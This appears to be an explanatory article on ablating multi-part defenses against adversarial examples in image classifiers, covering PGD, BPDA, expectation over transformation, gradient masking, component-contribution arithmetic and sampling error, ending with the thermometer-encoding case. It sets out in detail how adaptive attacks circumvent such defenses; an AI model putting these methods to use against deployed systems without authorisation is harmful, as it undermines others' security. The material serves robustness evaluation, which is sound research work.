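# Ablating a multi-part adversarial defense to find which part carries its robustness

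## What an ablation of a defense is and what it is for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. For example, changing each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice can make a classifier misidentify an object it had recognised. Researchers have published hundreds of models with defenses against such inputs over the past decade. Many of these defenses combine several parts, such as a filter that cleans the input, some randomness, a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, an extra term in the training loss, or an ensemble of networks. When a combined defense appears to resist attack, its overall score doesn't show which part is responsible, or whether any part is.

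Ablation is an experiment to find which part of a defense makes it robust. An evaluator removes a component, replaces it with something simpler or holds it fixed, then attacks what remains and measures how robustness changes. A *component* is any separable part of the defense, whether it acts during training or when the model runs. A *variant* is a version of the defense with a stated set of components left in. The *full defense* has every component active, as its designers specified.

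### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$, a changed input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $f(x') \neq y$ and $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. Under the most common measure, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\epsilon$ caps the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so a pixel with brightness 100 on the 0–255 scale may range from 92 to 108.

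The limit is part of the threat model, the assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or easy for anyone to falsify. Most of the defenses that evaluators have ablated claim *white-box* robustness, which means robustness against an attacker who knows the architecture, the weights and how the defense works. If the defense draws random numbers when it runs, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with this knowledge for a particular defense.

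Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally it would be

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\right].$$

The minimum is over every allowed perturbation, and nobody can search them all for a network of realistic size. The evaluator instead runs some attack $A$ and counts the inputs the network still classifies correctly. If the attack succeeds on an input, it proves that an adversarial example exists there, but if it fails, it shows only that $A$ did not find one. The measured value $R_A(f)$ is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy $R(f)$, leaving aside sampling noise.

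The same model's measured robust accuracy can vary widely with the attack used. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack and ran it on 49 non-random models from published papers, counting an input as lost if any of the four succeeded. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

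AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% under AutoAttack for 98 CIFAR-10 models from the public RobustBench leaderboard at the 8/255 limit, with the best model at 75.28%. These figures are also upper bounds on the models' true robust accuracy.

### The techniques an evaluator needs

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the default attack. It starts at or near the original input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the model's loss $L$, then clips the result back inside the perturbation limit. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

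$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the clipping. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels and the step is 2. A pixel that starts at 100, and whose brightening keeps raising the loss, goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and stays there.

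PGD relies on the gradient to find adversarial examples. A defense causes *gradient masking* when it makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The simplest way is to multiply the classifier's raw output scores by a large constant. Its decision stays the same for every input, but the probability of the chosen class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose scores were large enough to cause this. Their improved version of PGD, run on the cross-entropy loss, left the model with 79.67% accuracy, while the four attacks together left it with 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD work again.

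That case may well have been an accident of training, but other defenses mask gradients by construction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that 7 of 9 white-box defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing framework, cites a later finding that TRADES, a newer and widely used robust training method, also masks gradients under certain settings.

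Athalye and his co-authors proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for attacking defenses with components that have no usable derivative. For example, a pre-processor $g$ might round every pixel to the nearest of a few dozen brightness levels. Its output is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero. But rounding barely changes the picture, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. The attack uses the real rounding step in the forward pass and the identity function in the backward pass, so it evaluates the classifier's gradient at the rounded image. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but it is accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps.

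Randomness calls for a different fix. If a defense resizes the image by a random amount before classifying it, the gradient for one draw may be no help against the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(\theta, t_k(x), y),$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are random resizings that the attacker draws afresh at every step, and $\hat{g}$ takes the place of the single gradient in PGD.

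The method comes from work on physical objects, where the random element was the viewpoint. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) optimised the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle over random poses, lighting and camera noise. In 100 photographs of the turtle, an image classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and classified it correctly twice.

Adversarial training is a defense, and it turns up as one component of many larger ones. At each training step the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current batch and trains the model on the results, which is an approximate way of solving

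$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model against the strongest attack they tried. AutoAttack later reduced this to 44.04%, a small drop compared with the others in that study. The defense was one of only two among the nine ICLR 2018 defenses that did not obfuscate gradients, and attacks on it did not overturn its claims. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other threat models. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which Bunzel found to be 7.59 points lower on average for CIFAR-10 than in undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture. When a defense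 combines adversarial training with a new component, adversarial training is the natural first candidate for the source of any robustness that survives.

### How it differs from an ordinary ablation

In an ordinary machine-learning ablation, a researcher deletes a layer or a loss term and measures accuracy again on the same test set. In an ablation of a defense, the inputs have to change, because the definition of $R$ contains a minimum over $x'$ and the attacker solves that minimisation again for every variant. If the researcher removes a denoising filter, for example, the worst perturbation changes because it no longer has to survive denoising. The attack method may also have to change, for example from BPDA to plain PGD when the rounding step is removed.

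An evaluator who tests each variant with adversarial examples made against the full defense measures *transfer*, meaning whether an example made on one model or variant also succeeds on another. Transfer is useful to know, but it differs from the variant's robust accuracy.

Defense papers have long included ablation tables, but the results apply only to the attacks tested. *DiffuseDef* (2024) presents a defense for text classifiers and disables its components one at a time on a dataset of news articles. Under one of the three attacks, the full defense kept 84.5% accuracy. It kept 57.1% without the diffusion-based denoising, 64.2% without the ensembling, and 80.3% without adversarial training. The paper concludes that denoising and ensembling both contribute significantly, which is right for the attacks it used. The ranking might not hold against an attack built around the denoiser, and there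 is reason to check, because adversarial training mattered least in the table but has a long record of surviving adaptive attacks.

### Three questions that one table can seem to answer

A researcher may ablate a defense to learn which component lowers the measured attack success, which one gives real robustness, or which one an attacker has to defeat. These questions often have different answers, but the same table of results can look like an answer to all three.

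Measured attack success depends on both the defense and the attack. *ROPUST* (2021) fine-tunes an already robust model with a photonic processor and tests the defense by removing its components one at a time. Under a PGD-type white-box attack, accuracy fell sharply without either the secrecy of the processor's parameters or the substitute gradients used in training, while removing two other components made no difference. The paper repeated the study with Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients, and could not link any component to the robustness. This is consistent with the two important components mainly obstructing gradients and the rest of the robustness already being present in the underlying model, though the experiment does not settle it.

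How much a component contributes also depends on which other components are present. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that adding random noise to the input and smoothing over it gave no gain on the undefended model. The same smoothing gave consistent gains when combined with masking the neurons that the method ranked as unimportant for the predicted class. The gain disappeared when the neurons were ranked at random.

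Real robustness is harder to get at, and a little algebra explains why. Write the measured accuracy of a variant $V$ as $R_A(V) = R(V) + e(V)$, where $e(V) \ge 0$ is the share of inputs on which an adversarial example exists and the attack missed it. Let $F$ be the full defense and $F \setminus c$ the variant without component $c$. Then

$$R_A(F) - R_A(F\setminus c) = \big[R(F) - R(F\setminus c)\big] + \big[e(F) - e(F\setminus c)\big].$$

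The first bracket is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the difference between two attack errors, and it can be positive or negative. So although each measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true accuracy under attack, the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. A component that masks gradients makes $e(F)$ large and leaves $e(F \setminus c)$ small, so removing it produces the same sharp drop in measured accuracy as removing a component that truly protects the model.

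For example, the large scale of the output scores can be treated as a component and removed by dividing the scores by a constant. The classifier still makes the same decision on every input, so the first bracket is zero, but PGD now succeeds where it used to fail. The scale's apparent contribution is therefore entirely attack error. The only way to avoid mistaking attack error for robustness is to attack each variant separately, and strongly enough to keep both error terms small.

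An attacker may have to defeat a component that gives no real robustness. The rounding step described above adds almost no robustness of its own, but PGD fails until the attacker has dealt with it. Conversely, the attacker can ignore a component if the defense fails even with that component intact. The attacker uses the ablation to find a short list of parts whose failure makes the whole defense fail. With that list, the attacker can build a *simplified pipeline*, a variant of the defense chosen because it is easier to attack, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the full defense.

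That last step can fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried replacing a non-differentiable component with a smooth approximation on both the forward and backward passes, in effect attacking a variant without the real component. This attack was completely ineffective against one defense and many times less effective against another than BPDA, which keeps the real component in the forward pass.

### Where the method comes from

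Two documents turned ablation from an occasional trick into a recommended practice. The first is a set of guidelines that Carlini and colleagues from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen published in February 2019 as a "living document". It lists mistakes that had undermined earlier evaluations, explains the reasoning behind each item, and warns that following the list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. Among the items for special cases, it advises testing combinations with defense components removed and, if there are several components, arguing why they combine usefully.

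The guidelines use ablation more narrowly than later work does, as a control experiment on the attack. A defense is usually a series of changes to a base model, some meant to add robustness and others only to repair the side effects of those changes. The guidelines recommend removing the changes meant for security, keeping the repairs, and attacking the result. If the model still looks robust, the remaining parts are probably breaking the attack. If a tunable constant supposedly makes attacks harder, the evaluator should set it to a weak value and show that the model becomes vulnerable. For randomized defenses, the guidelines recommend fixing the randomness to a single draw and confirming that attacks then succeed. If a variant survives any of these tests, the evaluator should fix the attack.

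The search for the part of a defense that makes it robust became prominent a year later. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated thirteen peer-reviewed defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. They chose defenses that each illustrated a distinct idea and reported on every one they had initially selected, so the sample wasn't limited to defenses that broke. Earlier work had mostly shown only the finished attack, so they documented how they developed each one, from a first reading of the paper through hypotheses to the final result.

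They circumvented all thirteen, reducing accuracy substantially below what the defenders had claimed. The teams behind twelve of the defenses confirmed the results, and the thirteenth did not reply. Most of the defenders had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a post explaining why he and his co-authors did the work, counted only three of the thirteen papers without one. He found no new lesson in the failures, because the defenses had mostly just made gradient descent difficult, as in 2018. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same fault in research on model inversion, where attackers try to reconstruct a model's training data. Defenders there change the gradients and then test against fixed attacks.

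Tramèr and colleagues sorted their attacks by recurring theme, one of which is "Identify and target important defense parts". They observe that some defenses combine many sub-components in complex ways, and that inspecting them often shows that breaking one or two would be enough to defeat the whole defense. An attack on only those components is simpler, stronger and easier to optimise. They assigned this theme to six of the thirteen defenses, including pre-processors, an ensemble and a detector.

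Another of their themes is to attack the full defense, or something close to it, and to include every component if possible. Four of the six defenses are marked with both themes. The two themes are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because they apply to different stages of the work. An attacker takes the defense apart to choose a target, then has to attack the whole defense to show that it is broken.

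"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" argues that an automated tool cannot replace attacks designed by hand for each defense. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the same defenses, and it only partially succeeded against two that the paper's hand-designed attacks broke completely. The paper also states an informal theorem that for any proposed attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. An ablation that runs one fixed attack against every variant has the same problem, so the evaluator has to know what each component does before choosing what to remove.

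## Listing the parts and choosing which variants to test

A paper usually names the main components of its defense, but the code that produced the results may contain others, so an evaluator lists components from both. Carlini and colleagues suggest treating the source code as the definitive description, because a conference paper of about eight pages can't easily specify every detail.

### Reading the paper and the code

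Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen defenses, including a 2019 "generative classifier" derived from the theory of variational auto-encoders. They set the theory aside and wrote out what the released code does to an image. For each possible class, an encoder network produces the parameters of a random distribution, and the program draws ten hidden vectors from it. Two decoder networks reconstruct the image and the label from each vector. The class's score combines the image error, the label error and two terms for how probable the vector was. Finally, a detector rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual.

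An evaluator can remove or fix six parts of the defense separately: the four scoring terms, the random sampling and the detector. The networks have to stay because they do the classification.

Parts that act only during training need their own entries, because they affect the weights but leave no code in the running model. Another of the thirteen defenses had a complicated justification and training procedure, but at inference it only computed a feature vector and chose the nearest of a few fixed points, one per class. Its list therefore consists mostly of training parts, with very few for inference.

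The training half should include any retraining that the defense needs, even if nobody thinks of it as a defense. For example, *ROPUST*, the paper on the photonic-processor defense, could not link the defense's resistance to Square Attack to any component. Retraining only the ordinary final layer of the underlying robust models on natural images, with no defense module, reproduced that resistance.

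Some components are numerical operations that appear in the code but not in the paper. One ensemble defense combined many small classifiers, each trained on a different yes-or-no task, and reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.031, about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues found in its code that each classifier's output went through a sigmoid and then a logarithm before the softmax, and that the attack's loss took another logarithm. They compare this post-processing to $g(y) = \log(\exp(y))$. Mathematically $g(y) = y$, so deleting it cannot change a decision. But in 32-bit arithmetic $\exp(-200)$ rounds to 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and the gradient is lost. Accuracy fell below 20% when they removed the sigmoid and the logarithm and used a different loss. Repeating the attack with different target classes and starting points lowered it below 5%.

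A component may also do something other than what its name suggests. A detector from 2019 estimated an input's distance from the decision boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to turn it into an adversarial example. Its version of PGD left out the sign operator that normally makes every step the same size, so the count also depended heavily on the size of the gradient, which can be as large as 1 or smaller than $10^{-5}$. Tramèr and his co-authors thought the detector would probably have worked better with the sign operator, but its designers said they had left it out intentionally.

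The list of parts can change during an evaluation, so the evaluator should record which version of the code it describes. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined SABRE, a defense that filters an image before classifying it. After he broke the first version of the code, the designers released a second version that also rounded every pixel. They told him they had left the rounding out of their paper because it was not an important detail. A third version rounded in a different place, and a fourth removed all the rounding.

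### Saying in advance what each part should do

For each part, the evaluator notes when it acts, what it is for and how removing it should affect robust accuracy. The evaluator should write these predictions before the experiment, in a form that some result could contradict, as Krishnamachari (2026) advises for hypotheses in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*. If an ablation contradicts a prediction, the evaluator has misunderstood the part or the attack isn't working.

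The stated purpose matters because a component can do its job without affecting the score. In *ROPUST*, the processor squares the magnitude of its output. Removing this step made no difference to accuracy under attack, but the paper calls it a key component because it makes the processor's secret parameters hard to recover. The attack used in the ablation did not try to recover those parameters, so this component should be tested with an attack that does.

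*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defense for systems that spot defects in photographs of products. The paper runs the defense's two components separately and together. One component did most to restore the system's ability to tell a defective product from a sound one. The other improved this ability only modestly, but it preserved the map of where the defect is. An ablation that reported only how well the system detected defective products would have made the second component look nearly useless.

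Parts that repair side effects or support other parts need a different prediction, which is that they add no robustness of their own. The neuron-masking defense in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* passes each image through the network twice. With no masking and no added noise, two passes gave the same robust accuracy as one, and the paper concluded that the second pass was not masking gradients.

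### Ways of taking a part out

Deletion is the simplest operation. For a pre-processor, it means replacing the filter with the identity function. This is fair if the rest of the model can handle the changed input. A classifier trained on filtered images may do badly on unfiltered ones even without an attack, so the evaluator should also measure every variant's accuracy on clean images. If clean accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, robust accuracy cannot be above 60%, and some of the drop in robust accuracy may have nothing to do with the attack.

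The result of ablating a part in the middle of a network can depend heavily on what replaces it. Researchers studying language models commonly replace a component's output with zero, its average or its value on some other input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead looks for the constant that does the least damage. It found that most of the damage measured with the common replacements was typically avoidable, because they gave the rest of the network misleading information. An evaluator who sets a part of a defense to zero can mistake this kind of disruption for lost robustness.

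Replacing the part with a dummy, which keeps the computation but removes the idea behind it, avoids some of this. For example, the neuron-masking paper masked random neurons instead of the ones its ranking selected. If the dummy does as well as the real part, the idea didn't help.

Using a differentiable stand-in for a part only in the backward pass, as BPDA does, changes the attack but not the variant. If the stand-in is also used in the forward pass, the result is a new variant with its own robust accuracy, and the evaluator has to report it as one.

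The backward-pass stand-in is appropriate when the real part has no useful gradient and the stand-in behaves much like it. SABRE's filter was already differentiable, but its evaluation code replaced the filter's gradient with that of the identity function. When Carlini removed this stand-in, accuracy under attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell below 5%. With 100 attack steps instead of 7, it fell to 0%. In the second version, the supposedly differentiable rounding had a gradient that pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere, so Carlini had to add a stand-in.

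Holding a part fixed is a good way to test randomness. The generative classifier was so variable that it misclassified an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time, and attacks on its MNIST version reached only about 90% success. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the variability was the reason, so they fixed the seed used for sampling. The model's accuracy didn't change, and the attack then succeeded every time. The accuracy check makes the test fair, because a single unlucky draw could also have damaged the classifier.

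Many components have a constant that sets their strength, and changing it to weaken the component is often easier and more informative than deleting the component. SABRE's second version rounded MNIST pixels to 0 or 1, and Carlini's attack succeeded on only 21% of images. When he rounded to one decimal place instead, which allowed values such as 0.1 and 0.2, the attack succeeded on 100%. Rounding to 0 or 1 had erased most of the attack's changes, because the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3 and most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. For example, a black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 rounds back to 0, but stays at 0.3 when rounded to one decimal place.

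Rounding to black and white was responsible for SABRE's robustness on MNIST, although its designers had considered this step too minor to describe. Earlier work had reported a 13% attack success rate against this kind of rounding alone, so the rest of SABRE may even have reduced its robustness.

Finally, the evaluator can retrain the model without the part. This is the only real option for a part that acts during training, and it is often the fairest one for a filter that the classifier was trained with. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) removed one component of its encoder at a time, retrained the decoder and classifier, and adapted the attack to each version. Retraining tests whether a model built without the part would have been as robust, while deletion tests whether the finished model relies on it. Retraining takes more compute and needs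 a fair baseline.

Some parts of a defense can't be removed alone. To remove its substitute training gradients, *ROPUST* also had to remove a step that converts signals to binary values, so the resulting drop in accuracy could not by itself show which removal caused it. The paper had also removed only the binary step, with no effect, which suggests that the gradients were responsible. When removing one part requires removing another, the evaluator should look for an extra variant that removes only the second.

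### Measuring each part's contribution

Let $A(S)$ be the robust accuracy of the variant with the set of components $S$. In practice it is measured, like $R_A(V)$ earlier. $A(\varnothing)$ is the robust accuracy of the base model with no components, and $A(F)$ is that of the full defense.

Leave-one-out takes the full defense and removes component $i$:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) = A(F) - A(F \setminus \{i\}).$$

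Add-one-in starts from the base model and adds component $i$:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(i) = A(\{i\}) - A(\varnothing).$$

The two agree if each component adds the same amount whatever else is present. The pairwise interaction measures how far two components depart from this:

$$I(i,j) = A(\{i,j\}) - A(\{i\}) - A(\{j\}) + A(\varnothing).$$

A negative value means that the two components together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. They may be redundant, with each providing most of the protection that the other does. The value can also be negative because accuracy under attack is close to its upper limit, which is the variant's accuracy without an attack. A positive value means that each component makes the other more effective, as the noise and the masking did in the neuron-masking defense. If a defense has only two components, the interaction $I(i,j)$ is exactly $\mathrm{LOO}(i) - \mathrm{AOI}(i)$.

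All four terms are necessary. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), a paper on how the input features of a network combine, points out that removing two features at once mixes their separate effects with their interaction. Removing two features that do not interact can cause a larger drop than removing two that do, because each matters more on its own. An evaluator also cannot assume that the interaction is small. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) deleted units from a small digit classifier, first singly and then in pairs. Deleting one pair raised accuracy on one class by 5.16 percentage points, although deleting the two units separately raised it by only 3.14 and 0.45 points.

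### An invented example

Suppose a defense has three components: adversarial training ($T$), a penalty in the training loss that discourages the model's output from changing sharply near each training image ($P$), and a denoising filter applied to the input ($D$). $T$ and $P$ both make the classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input, so they should already be marked as possible duplicates in the component list. The numbers in this example are invented.

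| Components present | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| $T$ | 44% |
| $P$ | 43% |
| $D$ | 5% |
| $T$ and $P$ | 45% |
| $T$ and $D$ | 49% |
| $P$ and $D$ | 49% |
| $T$, $P$ and $D$ (full defense) | 50% |

The leave-one-out and add-one-in results are very different:

| Component | Leave-one-out | Add-one-in |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 50 − 49 = 1 point | 44 − 2 = 42 points |
| $P$ | 50 − 49 = 1 point | 43 − 2 = 41 points |
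| $D$ | 50 − 45 = 5 points | 5 − 2 = 3 points |

The defense needs $T$ or $P$ but gains very little from having both, as their interaction shows: $I(T,P) = 45 - 44 - 43 + 2 = -40$ points. Either column of results is misleading if read alone. A paper that published only the leave-one-out column would report that the filter matters most and that $T$ and $P$ hardly matter, but accuracy is 5% with only the filter left. In the add-one-in column, $T$ and $P$ each add more than 40 points, but together they add only 43.

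Adding $T$ raises accuracy by 42 points on the base model, by 44 when $D$ is present, by 2 when $P$ is present and by 1 when both are. The average gain is about 22 points, which isn't close to any of the four, so averaging doesn't help here.

Published leave-one-out tables can hide the same pattern. *DiffuseDef* concluded from the small loss after removing adversarial training that the defense did not depend on a specific adversarial training method. Adversarial training may have contributed little, or the denoiser and the ensemble may have compensated for its absence. Testing a variant with adversarial training alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

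### How many variants to run

With $k$ components that are each either present or absent, the full design has $2^k$ variants, and each variant needs its own attack. Three components give 8 variants, six give 64 and ten give 1,024. Running leave-one-out and add-one-in together takes only $2k + 2$ variants, including the base model and the full defense, which is 14 for six components. With three separable components, these 8 variants are the full design, so there is little reason to report a partial table.

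The evaluator can sometimes train fewer networks than there are variants. In the invented example, only $T$ and $P$ act during training. If the classifier doesn't have to learn from filtered images, the evaluator can train four networks and run each with and without the filter.

With longer lists, only some of the combinations can be tested. Krishnamachari warns that changing one factor at a time cannot detect interactions, and suggests fractional factorial designs, which test a structured subset of the combinations and still allow estimates of the main effects and selected interactions. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) deals with the much larger number of components inside a neural network by removing random subsets and estimating each component's effect from the results. If the subsets are so large that every variant is badly damaged, differences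 between the variants are weak evidence about the intact model. Removing 15% of the components caused a large drop in accuracy in ResNets, a family of image classifiers, but not in vision transformers.

Most defenses have few enough components for a simpler approach. The evaluator runs the base model, the full defense, and the leave-one-out and add-one-in variants, then tests pairs of components listed as doing similar jobs. If adding a component to the base model improves robustness a lot but removing it from the full defense changes little, it is probably redundant with another part of the defense. The evaluator then runs a variant without that component and its most likely duplicate.

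### Sampling error and the choice of images

Attacks are slow, so evaluators often run them on only part of the test set. The resulting accuracy then depends partly on which images they happened to pick. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the relevant formulas for language-model tests, and they apply equally to any score that counts right and wrong answers. For an accuracy $A$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error is

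$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}},$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. With 1,000 images and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the interval is about plus or minus 3 points.

The difference between two variants is even less certain. If the evaluator tests them on separate sets of 1,000 images, the errors combine and the interval is about ±4.4 points. In the invented example, the leave-one-out results of 1 point for $T$ and $P$ would then be indistinguishable from zero, and the 5 points for the filter would be barely distinguishable from it. An interaction combines four measured accuracies, so its interval can reach ±6 points.

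Differences this small are common in published ablations. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for its full method, and 44.3%, 42.2% and 44.3% when its three components are removed one at a time. The paper calls every component indispensable. If each accuracy were measured on a separate sample of 1,000 images, a 1.5-point drop would be well within the margin of error. Even with 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the margin would be about 1.4 points.

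Comparing variants on the same images reduces the error at no extra cost. Some images are easy to attack and others are hard, whichever variant is under test, so much of the luck in choosing them cancels out. Miller expresses this as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_1) + \mathrm{Var}(s_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_1, s_2)}{n},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two variants' scores on an image, 1 if the variant classifies it correctly under attack and 0 if not. The more the variants agree about which images are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error.

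Suppose that the full defense keeps 500 of 1,000 images and a variant keeps 470. On separate samples this would be a difference of 3 points, plus or minus 4.4, which is inconclusive. On the same images, the evaluator can count where the two disagree. Say that 50 images survive only with the full defense and 20 survive only with the variant. The difference is still 3 points, but the standard error is now

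$$\frac{\sqrt{50 + 20 - (50-20)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.0083,$$

or 0.83 points, and the interval shrinks to plus or minus 1.6. Krishnamachari recommends McNemar's test for paired predictions like these. It uses only the images on which the variants disagree: $(50-20)^2/(50+20) \approx 12.9$, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

How much pairing helps depends on the data. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how image models' accuracy changed when the same images were altered. For digital corruptions, pairing cut the variance of the measured change to about a third, and so the standard error by about 40%. For extreme cases of recaptured images, where the models' scores on the altered images hardly varied, the standard error shrank by less than 10%. Pairing should behave similarly in an ablation, helping most when both variants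 have middling accuracy and least when one has fallen to nearly 0%, where the difference is usually obvious anyway. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison in general.

All variants have to be tested on the same images. Some evaluations attack only the images that a model classifies correctly when clean, so the selected images differ between variants. It is safer to fix one list of images and count an image as a failure if the variant misclassifies it before any attack.

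Large tables need more caution, because twenty comparisons at the 5% level will produce one false positive on average even if no component has an effect. Krishnamachari advises choosing the main comparison in advance and correcting the others for their number. These intervals don't account for error from a weak attack or random variation between training runs, and testing more images reduces neither.

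## Adapting the attack to every variant

A weak attack can distort an ablation far more than the choice of images. The error it introduces can differ by tens of percentage points between variants, and the table then ranks the components by how much each one hinders that attack.

### How attack error distorts a component's contribution

A variant's measured robust accuracy $A(S)$ is its true robust accuracy $R(S)$ plus the attack error $e(S)$, so a component's measured contribution includes any change in $e(S)$ caused by removing it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls this kind of error the model's "obscurity to the adversary", and calls a model transparent if an efficient attack exists that makes the error small.

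An attack shows only that $R(S)$ is between 0 and $A(S)$, so the true leave-one-out contribution of component $i$ can be anywhere from $-A(F\setminus\{i\})$ to $A(F)$. Suppose the full defense keeps 80% accuracy under attack and the variant without the component keeps 50%. The measured contribution is 30 points, but on this evidence alone the true contribution could be anywhere from −50 to +80 points.

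A proof of robustness narrows the range. If the evaluator can prove that $R(S)$ is at least $L(S)$ for both variants, then

$$L(F) - A(F\setminus\{i\}) \;\le\; R(F) - R(F\setminus\{i\}) \;\le\; A(F) - L(F\setminus\{i\}).$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend proving robustness wherever possible, but current techniques often need a network designed for them, and they usually prove much less robustness than the best unproven defenses appear to have. In most ablations the evaluator has no useful $L(S)$ and has to make the attack error small instead.

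Gradient masking is one source of that error. Another is that PGD raises the model's loss, which is only a substitute for the attacker's goal, a wrong answer. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) illustrates the mismatch with a three-class network that still gives the right answer at the point where the loss is highest. For example, suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the other two classes 0.30 each. The answer is correct, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.45 and one rival 0.55. The answer is wrong, but the loss is lower, at about 0.80. An attack that maximizes only the loss ends at the first perturbation and fails. A component that changes how probability spreads over the wrong classes can therefore change $e(S)$ even if the gradients are accurate.

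### The case of thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, a defense that Buckman and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018, shows how far attack error can distort an ablation. A pixel normally enters a network as one number. This defense turns it into a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. It was meant to stop the network from responding almost linearly to small changes in brightness, a response that some researchers believed caused adversarial examples.

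The encoding is discrete, so ordinary gradient descent does not work on it. Its designers wrote an attack that does, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), and used it to test the defense and, with seven steps, to generate examples for adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defense with BPDA. In the backward pass they replaced each jump, at threshold $k/l$ for level $k$ of $l$, with the ramp $\min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$, which has a usable slope. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031, the two attacks gave these robust accuracies:

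| Components present | LS-PGA (the designers' attack) | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Encoding and adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50% accuracy under ordinary PGD, which works on this model because it has no discrete step. Adding the encoding appears to raise accuracy by 30 points, to 80%, when the attack is LS-PGA, but lowers it by 20 points, to 30%, when the attack is BPDA.

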